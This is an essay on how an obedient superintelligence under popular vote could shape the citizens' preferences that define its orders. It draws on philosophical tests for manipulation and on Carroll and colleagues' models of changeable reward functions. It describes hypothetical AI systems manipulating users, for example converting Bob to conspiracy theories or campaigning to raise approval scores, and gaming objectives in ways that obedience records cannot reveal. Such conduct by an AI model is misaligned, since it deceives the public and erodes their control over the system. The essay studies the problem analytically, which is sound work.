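# A superintelligence shaping the public preferences it is commanded to follow

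## How an obedient system comes to shape its own orders

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. One democratic answer to who should control such a system is the public. Under popular command, citizens vote on binding orders, and the system carries them out. But a system able to build and run a country's energy supply is also the best available source of advice on whether to build it. Citizens will ask it, as voters already ask much weaker chatbots about politics. Its answers will affect how they vote, and therefore what it is ordered to do.

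Influence here means any effect the system has on what citizens believe, want or vote for, whether or not anyone intended it. Manipulation is wrongful influence, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrongful.

Popular command keeps the ballot, unlike a scheme in which an AI system infers what people want from their data or comments. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives a reason for keeping it: people who vote settle for themselves how their preference counts, as one vote among equals, whereas a system that infers preferences from language gives them weights that hardly anyone can interpret. The paper also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom a democratic state arguably requires collective control that individuals share equally. Popular command meets both demands on polling day, but the system can shape people's preferences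 before then, while they are making up their minds.

### One ballot question

Suppose a country must decide whether to build a high-voltage network to carry wind and hydroelectric power to its cities. In spring a citizen asks the system whether the network would lower her bills. An honest answer would include several points. Bills would probably rise for some years while customers paid for construction, then fall by an amount that depends on gas prices, which nobody can forecast well. Pylons would cross a forest, and batteries near the cities might do part of the job more cheaply. Since she asked about bills, the system gives her four sentences on bills and one on the forest, and she next asks about gas prices. Her neighbour asks about the forest first and has a different conversation based on the same facts. By summer the two disagree about the network, although both are well informed.

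The system helps shape the citizen's later questions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point by analogy with research on media use, in which people choose content that suits their views, the content changes those views, and the changed views guide the next choice. The process does not always escalate, but a long run of questions about bills is weak evidence that she cared most about bills at the start.

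In autumn the country votes to build the network, with 54% in favour. The order lets the system choose the route, the contractors and the sequence of works. Four years later the country votes on whether to extend the network. By then the pylons are standing and some towns depend on the construction work. Citizens who want to know whether the first stage went well ask the system that built it before they vote on its next order.

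In human institutions, carrying out a project can already constrain or change a vote. In Maine, developers began work on a transmission line for Canadian hydropower in January 2021, about ten months before 59% of voters rejected it in a referendum (GBH, *Developers have right to finish transmission line to Mass., Maine jury says*, 2023). The state's highest court held that a retroactive ban would violate the developers' constitutional rights if they had completed substantial construction in good faith. A jury then found for them 9–0 (Ballotpedia, *Maine Legislative Approval of Certain Electric Transmission Lines Initiative (2021)*). The line began delivering power in January 2026 (NHPR, *CMP's new Maine power line starts delivering power to New England*, 2026). The early start allowed the developers to finish the line despite the vote. A system acting on an earlier, broader order could produce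 the same result without disobeying anyone.

Support for Stockholm's congestion charge grew after drivers began paying it. The city introduced the charge as a trial in January 2006, with a referendum to follow in September. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) traced opinion through six surveys. Excluding the undecided, support was 34% just before the trial and 53% four months into it, the same share as in the referendum. By 2011 it had reached 68%. Attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charges, still resembled those in Stockholm before the trial, so living with the charge is the most likely cause, though Eliasson offers several explanations of how it changed opinion and considers none conclusive. He thinks the politicians' decision to hold the vote after the trial was crucial. For the imagined network, opening a popular first section before the next ballot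 would look like a scheduling detail, even though it could affect the vote.

A record of perfect obedience would not show whether a system had shaped its own orders. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that a test that measures only whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

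### Why honest answers still move votes

Even a system that tells the truth and has no preference about the result must select which facts to present, because thousands of facts bear on an energy network and a citizen will read perhaps ten. It must also choose the order in which to present them.

Order and wording can matter a good deal. In the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, the civil servant Sir Humphrey Appleby explains how a pollster can get opposite results on national service by choosing which questions to ask first. Ipsos tested his two sets of questions on 2,158 British adults in February 2024, with half seeing each set, and described the test in *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters*. The Tribune's *How framing of survey questions makes a great difference* reports that 45% supported national service and 38% opposed it after the favourable questions, while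 38% supported it and 48% opposed it after the unfavourable ones. The scriptwriters loaded those questions on purpose, and an honest adviser would not use them, so the gap is weak evidence of how far a careful answer would move anyone.

An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which The Tribune also recounts, is a cleaner case because it described the same outcome in two ways, both accurate. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with the same average result, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described that certain outcome as 400 deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A system could always give both descriptions, and probably should, but it would still have to put one first.

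The wording of a ballot question can also bias the answer. In 2015 the UK Electoral Commission reviewed the draft question for the referendum on European Union membership. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *EU referendum should not be yes/no question*, the Commission judged the wording "not significantly leading" but recommended a different one, because the draft mentioned only the option to remain and some people saw it as biased. Eliasson notes that in Stockholm it mattered whether people spoke of a "road toll" or an "environmental charge", because each name tied a new issue to an attitude voters already held.

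The system can also sway public preferences by choosing how to state uncertainty. "The network will cost about 30 billion" and "the network will cost between 20 and 55 billion" may both be fair reports of the same forecast, but the second will worry more people.

The system then has to decide when to stop bringing out evidence. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) models the value of controlling that decision. A "leader" decides, one piece at a time, whether to bring out more evidence on a question. Each piece becomes public immediately, so the leader never knows more than the audience and never hides anything. When the leader stops, a "decision-maker" who has updated her beliefs correctly acts on them. The leader prefers the same action whatever the truth is.

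A simple example similar to the model shows the size of the advantage. Suppose voters start with a 30% belief that the network will pay for itself and will approve it if that belief reaches 50%. If evidence keeps arriving until they know the truth, they approve it 30% of the time. Suppose instead that the leader stops the evidence as soon as their belief reaches 50% and otherwise lets it continue. If voters update rationally, their final belief, averaged across all possible outcomes, must still be 30%. If each piece of evidence shifts belief only slightly, belief ends either at 50% or close to zero, so it must end at 50% in 60% of cases. The leader has doubled the chance of approval using only true and public evidence.

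The leader in this model has a preference, and the honest system by assumption does not. But the system must also stop presenting evidence at some point, and a close vote may depend on whether it stopped before or after the study on gas prices. Brocas and Carrillo also find that the leader's advantage shrinks when the decision-maker can gather evidence herself, and disappears when doing so takes no money or effort. This is somewhat reassuring if citizens have other sources of evidence. If the system is the only competent source, citizens who want more evidence must ask the same system that decided when to stop.

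A system that stays silent can still influence the vote. If it refuses to discuss the network, each voter keeps the beliefs she already had, which helps the side that gains from them. She may also draw conclusions from the refusal. Brocas and Carrillo distinguish withholding evidence, which makes an audience suspect bad news if it knows about it, from never gathering the evidence, which doesn't. So a system that declines to investigate a question may affect the vote less visibly than one that investigates and keeps quiet.

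Voters also can't be relied on to discount what they hear. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on AI summaries, the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that a summary shifted opinions even when varied search results appeared on the same page. It also suggests that the effect may be greatest on unfamiliar topics, which a new energy network would be for most people.

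Kanwal and Tran conclude that preventing AI systems from influencing preferences is "an implausible goal", and that even asking people what they want helps to form the answer. Their argument establishes that some influence is unavoidable, but not how much, and a system that is careful about the order and wording of its questions may stay much closer to the minimum than one that is not. Advice is also meant to have some influence. A citizen who learns that the network would double her bill, and votes no for that reason, has been well served.

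### Beliefs, values and turnout

That citizen changed a belief but still wanted affordable power, as she had before the conversation. Another might come away caring less about the forest and more about independence from foreign gas, though no new fact explains the change. A third might keep both his beliefs about the network and his values, but hear that the result is certain and decide not to vote.

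Kanwal and Tran's mathematical sketch treats a person's beliefs about the world and their preferences as separate quantities, each of which can change as the system acts, though they allow that one often drives the other. The separation is useful because a belief about bills can eventually be checked against the actual bills, while no measurement can settle how much a forest is worth.

Public support for a policy can change a lot without much change in beliefs about its effects. In Stockholm, Eliasson found that views on whether congestion charges relieved congestion changed little over the years. Yet even among people who thought the charges did nothing, support more than tripled from its lowest point. He suggests that people may resist change in either direction, or feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, neither of which would be a change in their deeper values. Many people also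 forgot that their views had changed. In 2006, 29% of those surveyed were yes-voters who said they had grown more positive that year, but a year later only 13% recalled any such change in 2006. Asking citizens whether the system has changed their minds would therefore be a poor way to find out.

Turnout can change the result of a vote even if no one changes their mind. If 52 of every 100 voters oppose the network and 48 favour it, a forecast of its defeat, accurate when made, might persuade ten opponents not to vote, and the network would pass by 48 to 42. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use election forecasts as an example of a prediction that alters what it predicts. They also describe a slower process, in which people develop their skills and habits while growing up in a world that already contains the AI system.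 If what people want depends on the system's operation, they write, satisfying those wants "shapes people rather than serving them". A child who learned about energy from the system will later vote on energy, and no one will be able to say what she would have thought without it.

### Weber's official and the master

The German sociologist Max Weber raised this worry early in the twentieth century. In *Bureaucracy*, he wrote that a political master is always "a dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. He applied this to absolute monarchs, to parliaments, and to a people who have the initiative, the referendum and the right to remove officials. Voting gives such a people authority over its officials without the knowledge needed to use it well.

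Weber attributed officials' power to their knowledge, not to their being indispensable. Slaves, he pointed out, were indispensable to the economies that relied on them, yet had no power. Officials increased their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and they preferred a parliament that knew little. They could also stall orders by ignoring them, as Prussian officials did when Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom.

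An obedient superintelligence would not stall, and it need not be secretive. It could patiently explain the network to anyone at any hour, and a citizen it taught might be less of a dilettante than any voter in history. This is a reason not to apply Weber's argument unchanged. But her knowledge would come from the system, and she would have few ways to check it without relying on the system again.

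The rulers Weber described had ways to check their officials. They set up councils in which experts checked one another. A constitutional king could control his officials better than an absolute monarch could, because he learned from public criticism what they would not tell him. Private firms knew their own trades better than the state did, since their mistakes cost them money. All of these checks depend on someone outside the office who knows at least as much as the official. By definition, a superintelligence knows more than any human about almost every subject, so people could seldom fill that role. A second system might fill it if it were independent, but a copy of the first would tend to repeat its errors.

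The official also briefed a minister or a parliament, and rivals could often get hold of the briefing, whereas the system speaks privately with every voter. Its answers to one citizen about bills and to her neighbour about the forest may each be fair, while forty million such answers together lean one way, and no one could notice this from a single conversation. Errors by many human advisers partly cancel out. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warned in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that even weak biases could significantly affect the distribution of political beliefs if enough citizens relied on the same few chatbots for information. Under popular command, those beliefs then become instructions to the system.

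Whether the public can stay in command of a system that shapes its preferences depends on three questions. The first is whether anyone can tell manipulation from the influence that any useful adviser has, since there may no longer be any public opinion unaffected by the system to compare against. The second is whether any feasible limit, such as a rule that the system stay neutral or a blackout during which it may not advise voters, would reduce its influence without leaving citizens too ignorant to command it. The third is whether voters are in command when they approve what the system promotes. Its conduct will tend to promote some outcomes over others, whether because of its goals, training, defaults or earlier orders. If voters approve those outcomes, but would have approved different ones just as readily had the system's conduct favoured them, it is hard to say in what sense they are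 giving the orders.

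## Philosophical tests for telling manipulation from other influence

Philosophers who write about manipulation mostly have advertisers, politicians and scheming friends in mind, and their examples often include a lie. A truthful and obedient adviser is a harder case. Suppose a citizen asks the system, a week before the ballot on the energy network, whether she should vote for it, and the system could give any of four answers. All four contain the same true points. They mention pylons in the forest and cheaper batteries, and they say that bills will probably rise for eight years and then fall, and that the network would make winter power cuts rarer.

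Most of the weighted answer is about the eight years of higher bills. The ordered answer gives every point the same space but opens with the later fall in bills and ends with the higher bills. The vivid answer describes the old oaks in the forest and the bare strip that would replace them, and she feels the loss as she reads. The tailored answer opens with power cuts, because she once told the system about a night when her father's oxygen machine stopped. Her neighbour is a keen walker, so his tailored answer opens with the forest.

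Any of these might change her vote, and none contains a falsehood. Whether any is manipulative depends on which account of manipulation is right.

### What happens in the listener

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) proposes that an attempt to influence someone's choice is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage" their ability to reflect and deliberate. He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open because manipulation comes in degrees. Subliminal advertising is meant to bypass thought altogether, for example, while a slanted description only biases it. Sunstein thinks it is hard to call an institution manipulative when it is just providing facts, but he makes an exception for disclosures that focus people's attention on one aspect of many. His example is a compulsory label on genetically modified food, which can raise a concern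 that critics of the label say has no objective basis. The weighted answer may have the same fault, because its emphasis on bills would have suited a question about bills, but the citizen asked how to vote.

Sunstein also says that manipulators often make one outcome vivid when a more neutral description would leave people freer to weigh everything, which counts against the vivid answer. Yet strong feeling can be part of thinking well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking don't seem obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them. Someone who has never seen the forest may be unable to weigh its loss against her bills until a description helps her imagine it. Sunstein offers no measure of how much reflection is enough.

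The philosopher Allen Wood, quoted in Christiano's *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022), defines manipulation more narrowly, as changing someone's mind in a way that "undercuts or subverts" the operation of their rational abilities. None of the four answers damages the citizen's ability to think, unless the vivid one distresses her so much that she can consider nothing else. Christiano objects that manipulators often leave a person's reasoning intact and exploit a weakness already in it. The ordered answer would do this if it relied on her giving extra weight to whatever she read first.

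Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The citizen can see which point came first in the ordered answer, but not how the order affected her opinion. Nor can she learn from the tailored answer that her neighbour's began with a different point. The system could fix that by adding a note that explains why it opened with power cuts and offers her the other version.

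Still, hiddenness is a poor definition of manipulation. Nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though their targets usually know what is going on. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, adds that if awareness were enough to undo manipulation, we might try to educate the victims when we should discipline the manipulators.

Applied to the four answers, the three tests give different results:

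| Answer | Too little engagement of reason? | Subverts reason? | Hidden influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | Perhaps, by fixing attention on bills | No | Partly: she sees the emphasis but not the alternatives |
| Ordered | Slightly | No | Yes, for most readers |
| Vivid | Perhaps, if feeling replaces thought | Only if distress overwhelms her | No |
| Tailored | Perhaps, if the memory ends her thinking | Only if fear overwhelms her | Yes, unless the system explains itself |

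Several of these entries would change with a different reader. Christiano argues that whether an act manipulates someone depends on that person's condition, since well-informed and cautious people are hard to manipulate. A forester might not be moved by reading about the oaks. A system that sent the same text to everyone could therefore manipulate some readers while usefully informing others.

A case devised by the philosopher Moti Gorin suggests that we can miss manipulation if we look only at the listener's reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies, and he knows Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God. James gives him rational arguments that God does not exist, and Jacques kills himself, as James had hoped. The arguments engaged Jacques's reason throughout, so anyone who thinks James manipulated him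 has to look for the fault in James's aims.

### What moves the adviser

Klenk defines manipulation as pursuing some effect on another person through a method that the influencer did not choose in order to "reveal reasons" to that person. A politician manipulates voters if he picks a photograph of foreign-looking people because it will inflame them, and not because it shows them any reason to vote for him. Klenk accepts that the listener's reaction is irrelevant to the definition, so a sincere attempt to show people reasons is not manipulative even if it fails, and an attempt to produce some other effect is manipulative even if it happens to show them good reasons.

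On this account, nobody can tell whether any of the four answers is manipulative just by reading it. The vivid answer is manipulative if the system described the oaks because sad passages keep people reading, but not if it described them because the citizen would otherwise have had no idea what the forest was like. The system also cannot defend the ordered answer by pointing out that something had to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares that defence to the case of a man on a packed train who is bound to bump into somebody and takes the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

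A related view, based on work by Christian Coons and Michael Weber, holds that a manipulator is indifferent to whether the other person reaches a justified conclusion. Christiano objects that people can manipulate with regret. They would rather give reasons, but they expect reasons to fail and care more about changing the other person's mind. Klenk's version avoids this objection because it concerns why someone chose a method, and the regretful manipulator chose his because it works.

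They differ more sharply on Christiano's other counterexample, in which someone offers an excellent justification but would have used a trick if necessary. Christiano thinks this person is manipulative but is not clearly manipulating anyone. Klenk would call it manipulation if the person chose the good argument only for its effect. Klenk's verdict is the more useful warning for a system that advises a whole country, because a system that chose good arguments only for their effect would drop them when they stopped working.

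Klenk suggests that where a machine's intentions are doubtful, its function or purpose can explain its influence instead. In his view, an influencer may have motives besides the wish to reveal reasons, but that wish should be robust enough to guide its choice of method across a range of circumstances. One could check this by comparing how well the chosen method and the available alternatives reveal reasons. Klenk offers this tentatively and admits that it doesn't settle whose motives count.

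An AI system may be easier to investigate in this way than a person, because its developers can ask it the same question thousands of times under different circumstances. Suppose they find that it describes the oaks only when the people rating its answers like sad passages. Under Klenk's test, that would be manipulation to get good ratings, though nobody was trying to affect the ballot. It is less clear that the system manipulated voters about the network, because Klenk excludes purely accidental influence.

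### A system with no purpose of its own

Under Christiano's own definition, one party manipulates another by influencing them through a flaw in their reasoning, knowing that this works because they don't notice the flaw or can't correct it. The flaw might be a false premise, a hasty inference such as guilt by association, or an emotion that interferes with thinking. The definition also requires that, without the flaw, the listener would have gone in a direction the influencer does not want.

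Employers who enrol staff in a pension by default rely on people's inertia, and he calls this a kind of manipulation. But he doesn't usually consider it wrongful, because of the same concern with conflict. In most cases, the result is what staff would have chosen with more time.

A superintelligence would easily meet the knowledge requirement, since it would probably know, as it composed the ordered answer, how much extra weight the citizen would give to the opening sentence. Whether it manipulates her then depends almost entirely on whether there is a conflict. If the system does not care how she votes, no choice of hers can go against its purpose, so it could steer millions of people without manipulating any of them.

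Christiano offers his definition of manipulation as a sufficient condition, and he doubts that anyone will find conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Conduct that falls outside the definition may still be manipulation, so his paper does not support clearing the system on that basis.

An obedient system would also have purposes, because voters give it orders. After the first ballot, its task is to build the network. Four years later, a citizen who wants the work to stop asks the system whether to vote for the extension. The system has no will of its own, but her vote could cut short the task it is carrying out. If it exploited her errors to protect that task, there would be a real conflict between its purpose and hers. Separating the part that advises from the part that builds might reduce this danger.

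Developers are another source of purposes. Christiano notes that an algorithm selects its targets according to ends that its programmer set, and a developer who earned money from each question would want people to keep asking. (Whether a training objective can itself reward changing what people want is a mathematical question, taken up in the next section.)

That leaves a system with no stake in the ballot, but whose training accidentally made its answers favour yes strongly enough to decide the result. On Christiano's account this is not manipulation, and he has a point. A faulty compass can wreck a ship without manipulating the captain, who can blame whoever should have checked it. Christiano also describes "objective" manipulation, in which an impersonal process reaches many people and exploits the weaknesses of only a few. But even this requires someone to start the process and at least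 welcome the damage to people's reasoning.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation without requiring purpose. He argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other, and he calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. By this definition, the system with the accidental lean can manipulate, but so can an adviser who makes an honest mistake, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. Christiano's requirement seems right for deciding whom to blame, but it is too narrow for deciding whether a public can rely on the system it commands, since an accidental lean distorts the vote as much as a deliberate one.

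### The power to choose the answers

The tests so far apply to one adviser speaking to one listener. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, think that this focus misses most of what is troubling about using AI to analyse people's data and shape their behaviour. They distinguish "interactional" objections, which concern harm to individuals, from "structural" objections, which concern the distribution of power and knowledge, and effects that are trivial for each person but large in total.

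Benn and Lazar do count a single act as manipulation if it undermines a person's decision-making power, for instance by preying on her emotions or mental shortcuts. The influence need not be secret, because many shortcuts affect even people who know about them. This also limits how much the system's explanatory note could help, since the citizen might read it and still be thinking about the oxygen machine. But Benn and Lazar regard most tailoring as a modest wrong. It rarely changes what any particular person does, and they argue that a manipulator shows someone less disrespect when the attempt is unlikely to succeed.

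Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that has only a small chance of changing each person's choice but changes many choices across a population. If a ballot would otherwise pass 54 to 46, an answer that switched one in thirteen yes-voters to no would reverse the result. Benn and Lazar object mainly that a few people have the means to do this and the rest of the public can't find out how well it works. Suspicion alone also does damage, because citizens who believe that others are under outside influence have less reason to argue with them in good faith.

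On this view, it matters little which of the four answers the citizen receives. Whoever chooses the answer for forty million people has the power, even if every answer were completely fair.

Putting the system under voters' command may not answer this objection. Benn and Lazar were writing about private companies, whereas voters could order the system to change how it answers, but they would have to judge the answers largely by what the system had taught them. A later section on democratic theory considers whether the power to give such orders amounts to control.

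Christiano gives the example of a frightened patient who knows little medicine and must decide quickly, so a seller of expensive treatment could almost dictate his choice. A conscientious doctor can present the options without manipulating him, and Christiano thinks a recommender system could conceivably do the same. But he says most patients are saved by belonging to a network of people, some of them better informed, whose opinions they can seek, rather than by their own understanding. If the patient's friends and doctor all consult the same system, their opinions are no longer much of a check on it.

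The structural objection has a practical weakness, which Benn and Lazar largely concede, because someone has to exercise power over what people see in order to correct the problem. They worry that leaving this to technology companies would make everyone more dependent on them, and they think giving governments the same access would be worse. The objection also doesn't help the system decide what to tell the citizen who has asked how to vote. The system still needs some standard for the order and tone of its reply.

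### Endorsement on reflection

Perhaps the citizen herself can supply that standard, so that influence is acceptable if she would endorse it after reflecting on it. Several of the accounts already described include versions of this idea. Christiano considers political persuasion wrongful when it exploits flaws in people's reasoning for an end they would reject if "more fully rational". Sunstein says that manipulation often leaves people feeling justifiably betrayed. The proposal also allows influence that people welcome, such as a little manipulation that benefits a smoker who desperately wants to quit.

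Suppose the system shows the citizen all four answers and explains how it composed them. She might approve of the weighted one because bills matter most to her, and resent the ordered one as a trick. With the tailored answer, she might be glad that the system remembered her father, or feel that it had used his illness.

Influence can also produce a person's endorsement of it. Imagine that a woman receives vivid answers about forests from a superintelligence for ten years and comes to care deeply about them. Looking back, she approves of the influence because she believes the answers helped her see what matters. Had she spent those years receiving tailored answers about power cuts, she might have come to care more about a secure supply and approved of that influence instead. Her endorsement is a circular test here, because she judges the influence by the values it gave her.

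One reply is to have her reflect on the history of her values as well as their content. The philosopher John Christman holds that people are autonomous with respect to a motive if they would not feel alienated from it after adequate reflection, including on how it arose. Pham, Rubel and Castro draw on his account in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*. Considering history improves the test, because a citizen might well revise her views if she learned that the system had described oaks to her 200 times, and had described a family without power to her neighbour just as often. But she would have to get that history from the system, and she would judge it by standards that the same 200 conversations had helped to form.

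Pham and colleagues also show that a group can fail the test even when its members pass. They use the example of "Do So!", a campaign that encouraged abstention in Trinidad and Tobago's 2010 election. It grew out of a real protest, but the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica amplified it among the young, expecting Afro-Caribbean youth to stay at home while Indo-Caribbean youth voted as their parents told them to. The firm's chief executive boasted of a swing of about 6%, though he tended to exaggerate and nobody knows the true effect. Pham and colleagues argue that a young abstainer might sincerely have endorsed his own decision, but young voters as a group could not have endorsed what happened. If the system asked citizens one at a time whether they approved of its advice, it could miss this kind of harm completely.

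Another reply is to test for hypothetical rather than actual endorsement, as Tarsney does with semi-ideal conditions and Christiano with a more fully rational voter. The system then cannot pass simply by making the real citizen grateful. This helps with beliefs: if the ordered answer led her to expect lower bills within two years, she would clearly reject that belief once she saw the forecast. It helps much less with the worth of a forest, because two perfectly informed and careful people can disagree about it. Someone must also work out what she would endorse under better conditions, and the system itself is the most capable of doing so.

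One could instead ask her before the influence begins. She might agree in advance that the system may use her personal history to choose examples but not to choose which side to put first. The system's later answers can't influence consent she has already given. A drawback is that people often learn to value things they once knew nothing about. Prior consent is also impossible for someone who has learned from the system since childhood.

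None of these replies removes the circularity, but together they suggest a way to measure it. Researchers could give the vivid answer to one group and the tailored answer to another, then show both groups both answers and explain how the system had chosen them. If each group approved of the answer it received first and rejected the other, their approval would be very weak evidence for either answer. If both groups rejected the same answer, that would be fairly good evidence against it.

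### What an observer could establish

An answer fails Klenk's test if the system chose it for its effect on the vote. It also fails Christiano's if it exploited a flaw to get a result the citizen would otherwise have opposed. An answer does well under almost every account if the system chose it to make the considerations clear and disclosed the tailoring. Most of an adviser's choices of emphasis and tone fall between these clear cases, and the philosophers disagree about them even when they know all the facts.

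According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wood prefers to use "manipulation" without built-in condemnation, so that people can first identify the objective facts and then argue about whether the conduct is wrong. Inspectors could follow this advice by recording how much space each point received, which came first, and how answers differed between groups of citizens.

How much they found would depend on their access. The citizen could discover the tailoring by comparing answers with her neighbour. Detecting a national lean would take a large sample of private conversations, which many people would be reluctant to share. An inspector trying to find out why the system mentioned power cuts first would have to rerun it under different conditions and understand the alternatives it passed over. With a superintelligence, the inspector might need another AI system to explain those alternatives.

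An inspector with complete access could catch a false forecast, an undisclosed change of emphasis or a habit of favouring whatever pleased the raters. But he would not learn what the citizen would have thought of the forest without the system's influence, so he could not certify that her settled view was her own.

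## Models of a system that can change the preferences it serves

A system with no view about the energy network may still have an incentive to influence the people who vote on it. The incentive would come from its objective, the quantity that its training or design leads it to maximise. If that quantity goes up when citizens change what they want, a capable system will tend to change their preferences, as it would anything else that raised the quantity. Mathematical models can show when this happens. They also let a modeller run the same scenario with and without the system, a comparison that no one inspecting real conversations can make.

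### A person whose judgement can change

The usual model of an AI system making a series of decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that gives every step a score. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what a human wants and stays the same.

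*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a person's reward function stays fixed. Its model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, gives the person a set of possible "cognitive states", each with its own reward function. A cognitive state includes everything that affects how the person would judge an action, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. Each action can change both the world and the person's cognitive state. The same person may therefore score the same event differently today and next year, and the model doesn't determine which score should count.

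Their main example is a man called Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him sceptical or makes him sceptical again. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | +10 | −100 |
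| Converted | −100 | +100 |

No policy is best by the standards of both the sceptical Bob and the converted Bob. The sceptical Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he later came to like it, while the converted Bob would want the system always to show it, even if he later lost interest.

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing scores 10 × H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100 × (H − 2). Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but showing him conspiracy theories scores higher over three (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100). So a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, and he will approve of everything it does from the second step onwards. Carroll and colleagues point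 out that some recommender systems have an objective much like this one, because developers train them to maximise clicks over time and each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues prove that the result holds beyond Bob's particular numbers, for a class of cases with two cognitive states and a permanent change from one to the other. If the average score per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it, then scoring by current preferences gives the system an incentive to influence preferences once it plans far enough ahead. This is true however large the initial loss in score, because the loss happens only once.

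One repair is to score everything by what Bob wanted at the start. If he was sceptical then, the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers his scepticism it will convert him back. Asking him again periodically may not help, since a converted Bob would ask to stay converted. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

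Scoring by initial preferences can also give a system a reason to change them. Another of their characters, Derek, has always wanted to be a poet, although being one would make him miserable. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him until he becomes a poet and hates it. It will then keep him working as a poet, even though he now scores each further step at −10.

### The same sums for an electorate

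Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could describe a society if the combined preferences of its members replaced those of one person, but they do not work out an example. The energy network can serve as one. Suppose that citizens vote every year on whether they approve of how the system has behaved, and that its score is the percentage who approve. In a year when the system leaves opinion alone, 55% approve. It could instead campaign, mentioning power cuts at the start of as many answers as possible, until the public cares more about a secure supply than about the forest. People resent this in the first year, and approval falls to 20%. From then on it is 90%, because people have come to fear power cuts and welcome the reminders.

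The campaign and the quiet policy each score 110 points over two years. The campaign scores higher over three years, by 200 to 165, and over ten, by 830 to 550. The system has broken no order, and by the second year the voters would order it to continue.

The system's incentive to campaign depends on how votes are counted. If it earned one point for each year in which a majority approved, it would lose the first year's point by campaigning and gain nothing, because the quiet policy already wins every vote with 55% approval. But if approval under the quiet policy were 45%, the system would earn nothing without the campaign, and it would need to win over just over five in every hundred voters to get a majority.

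Fixing the preferences expressed at the first ballot would remove the reward for winning later votes, but it would tie the country to that ballot. If voters first asked for cheap power above all, the system might cover the hills with pylons. People who lived among the pylons might then come to value the view they had lost, but the system would keep building because it still served the original vote.

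Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system that looked only one year ahead would not start the campaign, because it would foresee the resentment but not the later approval. But it would also miss any harm that took more than a year to appear. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts attention at first and later leaves users disillusioned. An adviser with a short horizon might similarly flatter citizens. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning period removes every incentive to influence people's preferences.

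### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. The table shows the best policy for Bob and for Derek under each objective. Bob starts out sceptical except where noted.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry |
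| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone, or keep him converted if he started that way | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person he would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided his preferences develop as they would have without the system | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
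| Myopic | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Leave him alone, or keep him converted if he already is | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged | One state that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every state he could reach, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

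Scoring by people's final judgement allows the most influence, because it leaves out any objections they had before their preferences changed. It is fairly close to a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the developer rewards whichever they preferred.

Only the constrained objective and unambiguous improvement leave both men alone, and they do so by being very cautious. Carroll and colleagues show the drawback of this caution with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She would resent the first nudge, but once she had some energy she would be glad of it and want more. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any objective that uses only the scores must treat the two alike. If it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana. A public that resented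 a lesson in energy economics and was later grateful for it would have the same scores too. Someone therefore has to judge which change was legitimate in order to tell education from indoctrination.

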